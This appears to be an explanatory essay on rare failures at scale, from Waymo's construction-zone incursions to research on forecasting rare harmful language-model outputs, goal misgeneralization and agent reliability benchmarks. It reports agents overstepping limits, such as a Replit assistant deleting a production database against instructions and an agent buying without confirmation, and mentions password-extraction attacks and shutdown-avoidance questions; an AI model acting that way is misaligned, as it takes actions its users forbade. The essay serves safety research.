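On average, Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The company reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study over about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The advantage varies by city, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety put it at 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles also make the mileage record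 hard to interpret.

Freeway construction zones were a persistent exception. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first incidents:

- On 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

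Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents. It found that the software had failed to recognise construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In June it updated the software to recognise the zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when uncertain. All 3,871 affected vehicles had the update by 29 June.

The incidents resumed in the autumn, with Waymo reporting eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One car also drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite the earlier fixes, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public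 Safety’* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere.

The crash figures and the ban are compatible. Waymo says that the autumn closure incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they add nothing to a count of injury crashes. But 11 incidents are too few to show that such entries are safe. Even if the incidents were independent, 11 without a collision would be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a collision risk as high as 24 per cent per entry. They were probably not independent. Human drivers seldom make the same mistake in the same place on the same day, but Waymo's cars all run similar software. If one wrongly enters a closure, others are likely to do the same, as the seven entries on 18 May suggest.

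A closed lane fits the idea of a long tail better than that of a black swan, because a signed ramp, a gap between cones and a line of police cars are different cases that call for much the same caution. It is not a black swan because nobody was hurt and the hazard was familiar. Construction is one of the 11 categories in the 2025 dataset, and its criteria include road closures. By April at the latest, the hazard was also a known unknown. Waymo had identified it and explained the failures, but did not understand them well enough for the June fix to hold.

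Something similar may have happened with school buses. Waymo released an update in late 2025 to keep its cars from passing stopped buses, but most of the violations now under federal investigation happened after the company said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The closures support the 2021 premise about scale more strongly than LAION-C does. The company had hundreds of millions of driverless miles, a purpose-built simulator and a recent software fix, yet its vehicles still could not handle a hazard it had already identified. But the closures count against the 2021 claim that strict rules almost always follow a catastrophe, because California acted before anyone was hurt.

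In late November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix. Keeping the cars off freeways reduces their exposure to closed lanes, but they will remain just as vulnerable until new software changes how they respond.

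## Rare failures at scale and agents that do the wrong thing well

A fleet that drives hundreds of millions of miles meets odd road closures far more often than any single driver does. Language models work at a larger scale still. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, contrast the billions of queries that models answer every day with test sets of hundreds or thousands. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million, and each failure is independent of the others. Over a million queries, the expected number of harmful answers is one, and the chance of at least one is:

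*1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%*

A small test would almost certainly miss such a fault, as in the expected-loss example, but at a billion queries a day, users would receive about 1,000 harmful answers.

The 63 per cent figure assumes that failures are independent. If they come in batches of 100, because one software update or popular prompt causes them all, the expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of any failure falls to about 1 per cent and each incident is 100 times as large. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) simulates a fleet of customer-service agents that share a common risk factor. On average, a dangerous trigger occurs in 3 per cent of episodes. The simulation's settings imply a rate of about 0.25 per cent when the shared factor is at its median, but 41 per cent or more in the worst 1 per cent of conditions.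 These numbers are only illustrative, but many copies of one model plausibly share such a factor, and their average failure rate would then be a poor guide to tail risk.

### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, get more out of a small test by looking beyond whether each answer was good or bad. A query that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. They therefore estimate its elicitation probability, *p*, which is the probability that the query, sampled once, makes the model show a specified behaviour. They convert this into a score:

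*score = −log(−log p)*

The score rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives reason to expect that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to queries too rare to appear in the test.

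In a test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores are the top 1 per cent. Suppose the threshold for the top 1 per cent is a *p* of 0.000001, and the threshold for the top 0.1 per cent is 0.0001. Between the two, −log *p* shrinks by a factor of 1.5. If the line is straight, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold step in rarity:

| Share of queries above the threshold | Threshold *p* | −log *p* | Score |
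|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (measured) | 0.000001 | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 0.1% (measured) | 0.0001 | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 0.01% (forecast) | 0.0022 | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 0.001% (forecast) | 0.017 | 4.1 | −1.41 |

The worst query in the test would produce the behaviour about once in 10,000 tries, while the worst of 100,000 queries would produce it about once in 60.

The team tested the method on two Claude models and their base models, using 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. On requests for dangerous information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is.

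The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the remaining 28 per cent were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method did better on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as whether to avoid being shut down, though a model's answer may not match what it does in a real task.

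Even a good forecast of the worst query can understate the danger, because small probabilities add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and found that it could be high even when no single query was likely to cause harm.

Measuring *p* takes a lot of compute. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed harmful wording, which is faster but misses every other wording of the same content. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. The method draws answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weights each answer by the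 original model's probability of giving it divided by the altered model's. If the altered model gives a certain bad answer 20 per cent of the time and the original gives it 0.01 per cent of the time, each occurrence counts as 1/2,000. About 100 of 500 samples from the altered model would be that answer, which gives the correct estimate of 0.01 per cent, whereas 500 samples from the original would most likely contain none.

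On five small open models, this method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to a model's internals and relies on an automated judge to recognise harm. The results also show that a single answer reveals little about the risk. One model answered 1.6 per cent of a set of harmful requests when it replied once to each, but 74 per cent at least once in 10,000 tries. Rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

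Angell and colleagues also used 30 per cent of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70 per cent, with good results. But they had 25 rewordings of each request and split the collection at random, so most requests probably had versions in both parts. This makes the experiment a useful test of whether a forecast carries over to new phrasings, but not of whether it carries over to new subjects.

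### The limit of forecasting, and training for predictable failure

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and testers must say in advance which behaviour they are looking for. The method can therefore show that a known failure will become common at scale, but it cannot detect a black swan, because nobody has specified the behaviour or sampled the kind of input that causes it.

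The forecast can fail even without a shift in distribution. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine a dangerous kind of prompt that makes up one in 100 million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. The line would then describe only the ordinary prompts and be too low. Something similar happens with real users. On prompts labeled "toxic" in a public collection of chats, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of a reply opening with an offensive word for all eleven models they tested.

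A better forecasting formula cannot help if a model's behavior on ordinary prompts reveals little about its behavior on unusual ones. Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test, and adjust the model to shrink the forecast error. The error could also shrink because the model became reliably dangerous. In one trial without safeguards, the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a risk score.

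They tested training for predictability in a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts would miss them about 87 per cent of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts would almost always include some. Training for predictability cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary training against leaks cut it by a factor of less than 6, though it lowered the worst leak probability about as much. In a second experiment, an agent crossed a grid in which a few layouts contained many traps. Training for predictability cut the error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance cut it by a factor of 15. The advantage of training for predictability became clear only when the team also corrected each forecast for its typical bias, which raised the factors to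 52 and 26.

On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method that barely changed the model improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets and reduced overall squared error by a factor of three. All of these tests used new examples of the kinds of input that appeared in training. The method can make a rare hazard more predictable once developers know enough about the hazard to sample it.

### Competent errors

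These forecasts concern behaviour that a tester can recognise in a single answer. Agents act over many steps, and they can do each step well while heading for the wrong result. The 2021 paper calls these failures competent errors. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in computer-generated mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent still navigated new mazes skilfully, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

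An agent that lacked the ability would have got stuck or wandered about. Langosco and colleagues argue that the skilful failure may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas incompetence causes only accidents. The MNIST example could not support this step in Hendrycks's argument about existential risk. The maze shows that an agent can keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal when conditions change, though only in a toy setting.

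It also shows that going to the corner and going to the cheese earned exactly the same reward in training, so only ease of learning favoured one over the other. In another maze, the team trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether that is an error depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, which the agent could not have learned from its training.

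A few unusual cases in training can greatly change what an agent learns. In a platform game where the coin always lay at the end of the level, agents learned to run to the end and often missed the coin once it lay elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why such cases are easy to neglect. Suppose an agent has to find cheese in a maze, a perfect run earns 1 point, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may never correct this behaviour.

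Their remedy is to train on the mazes with the highest regret, where the agent's score falls furthest below the best agent's. If an agent ignores the cheese, those are the mazes where the cheese isn't where the agent goes, so it keeps training on them until it learns to go to the cheese. They prove that an idealised version of the technique prevents the failure under any shift within the set of mazes that the designers can generate. In experiments, existing versions reduced wrong-goal behaviour but did not always remove it. The proof also requires a correct reward in the unusual mazes, so someone must still know how the agent should behave there.

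Evidence from language-model agents is less clear, because nobody controls their training in the same way. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists sending an email to the wrong recipient and making a transfer to the wrong account among the most common mistakes that agents make with tools. These mistakes resemble the 2021 example of a flight to the wrong destination, but some may occur because the agent is not capable enough. An agent that invents an account number, for example, has failed at a basic part of the task.

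A clearer case is an agent that runs out of working memory and summarises what it has done so far. The summary may omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and the agent then continues as skilfully as before without that restriction. Li, Fung and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions. No attacker is involved, and every individual command may be correct.

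Checking an agent's work step by step may therefore not reveal that it has the wrong aim. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for step-by-step supervision comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can judge each step on its own. That evidence does not show that such supervision catches an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. The agent may not notice that something is wrong either. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) found that many agents overlooked unexpected changes in their surroundings.

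### How reliable agents have become

Three public incidents prompted Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, to ask whether the usual tests miss such failures. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The Princeton team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service.

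The team used twelve metrics, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each agent attempted every task five times. If it succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is:

*(2p − 1)²*

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds three times out of five scores only 0.04. The score therefore separates reliability from accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Models became better at estimating their overall success rate but remained inconsistent from one attempt to the next.

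Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because violations are a tail phenomenon. An agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent would look excellent on average. Their separate safety score multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracts the result from 1. Severity ranges from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for the worst, so an agent with minor violations in 4 per cent of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one with the gravest violations in 1 per cent. In the earlier example of expected loss, the rare failure did 10,000 times as much harm as the ordinary one. This scale cannot represent that difference, because it rates the worst violation as only four times as severe as a minor one.

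To measure robustness, the team compared each agent's normal accuracy with its accuracy when tools returned errors, data fields were renamed, date formats changed or instructions were reworded. Most models scored near the maximum on tool errors and format changes. Rewording caused much more variation between models, and several had pronounced drops in accuracy on GAIA. The mildness of the tool failures may explain why agents handled them better than rewording. The team injected faults into 20 per cent of calls, but their published procedure retries each faulty call up to three times, with a higher chance of success each time, so only about 2 per cent of calls would end in an error.

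By the 2021 paper's standard, most of these perturbations are mild rather than "wild", because most models barely lost accuracy. A date in an unfamiliar format belongs to the long tail at most. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only a limited range of the conditions agents meet in use, and they recommend benchmarks that generate new conditions automatically.

### Environments with shocks and feedback

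Few tests of agents go further. Li, Fung and colleagues reviewed 40 safety benchmarks for agents and concluded that robustness "remains effectively unbenchmarked". *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) leaves tests against rare power-grid events and tool outages to future work. However, the 2021 paper proposed interactive environments with irreversible shocks and feedback loops, and some researchers have built parts of them.

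*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has an agent run a simulated startup for a year. The agent manages employees and chooses contracts, some from hostile clients, while a growing payroll makes early mistakes harder to repair. Only three of 12 models consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they started with, although the best averaged $1.27 million. One cause of failure was taking on too many tasks at once. Unlike a fixed test set, the simulation includes feedback from the agent's earlier decisions, but it presents ordinary business problems rather than new kinds of events.

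*ReLiveGym* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It replays weeks of real news, market data and social-media posts in order, and agents monitoring them must decide when to act. Real events can include surprises that no designer thought of. But a replayed market does not react to what an agent does, so an agent could not cause anything like the Flash Crash there.

The closest match to the proposal is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a simulated town populated by language-model agents. The agents remember one another, compete for resources and hold votes that can permanently delete an agent or change the rules for everyone. The experimenters can also stage sudden scarcity or infrastructure failures, which they call "genuine black swan events" from the agents' point of view. The qualification is needed because the experimenters have to think of each event first.

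In a 15-day study, five such towns started with identical roles and rules, and their outcomes ranged from stable government to the collapse of the whole population. Models also behaved differently in a mixed town than among copies of themselves, so testing one agent alone may not predict how it acts among others. The study varied the underlying model but did not compare towns with and without a shock. It also ran only one town for each condition. Feedback loops can turn a small accident on the first day into a large difference by the fifteenth, so it would take repeated runs to tell whether a town failed because its model was fragile or by chance.
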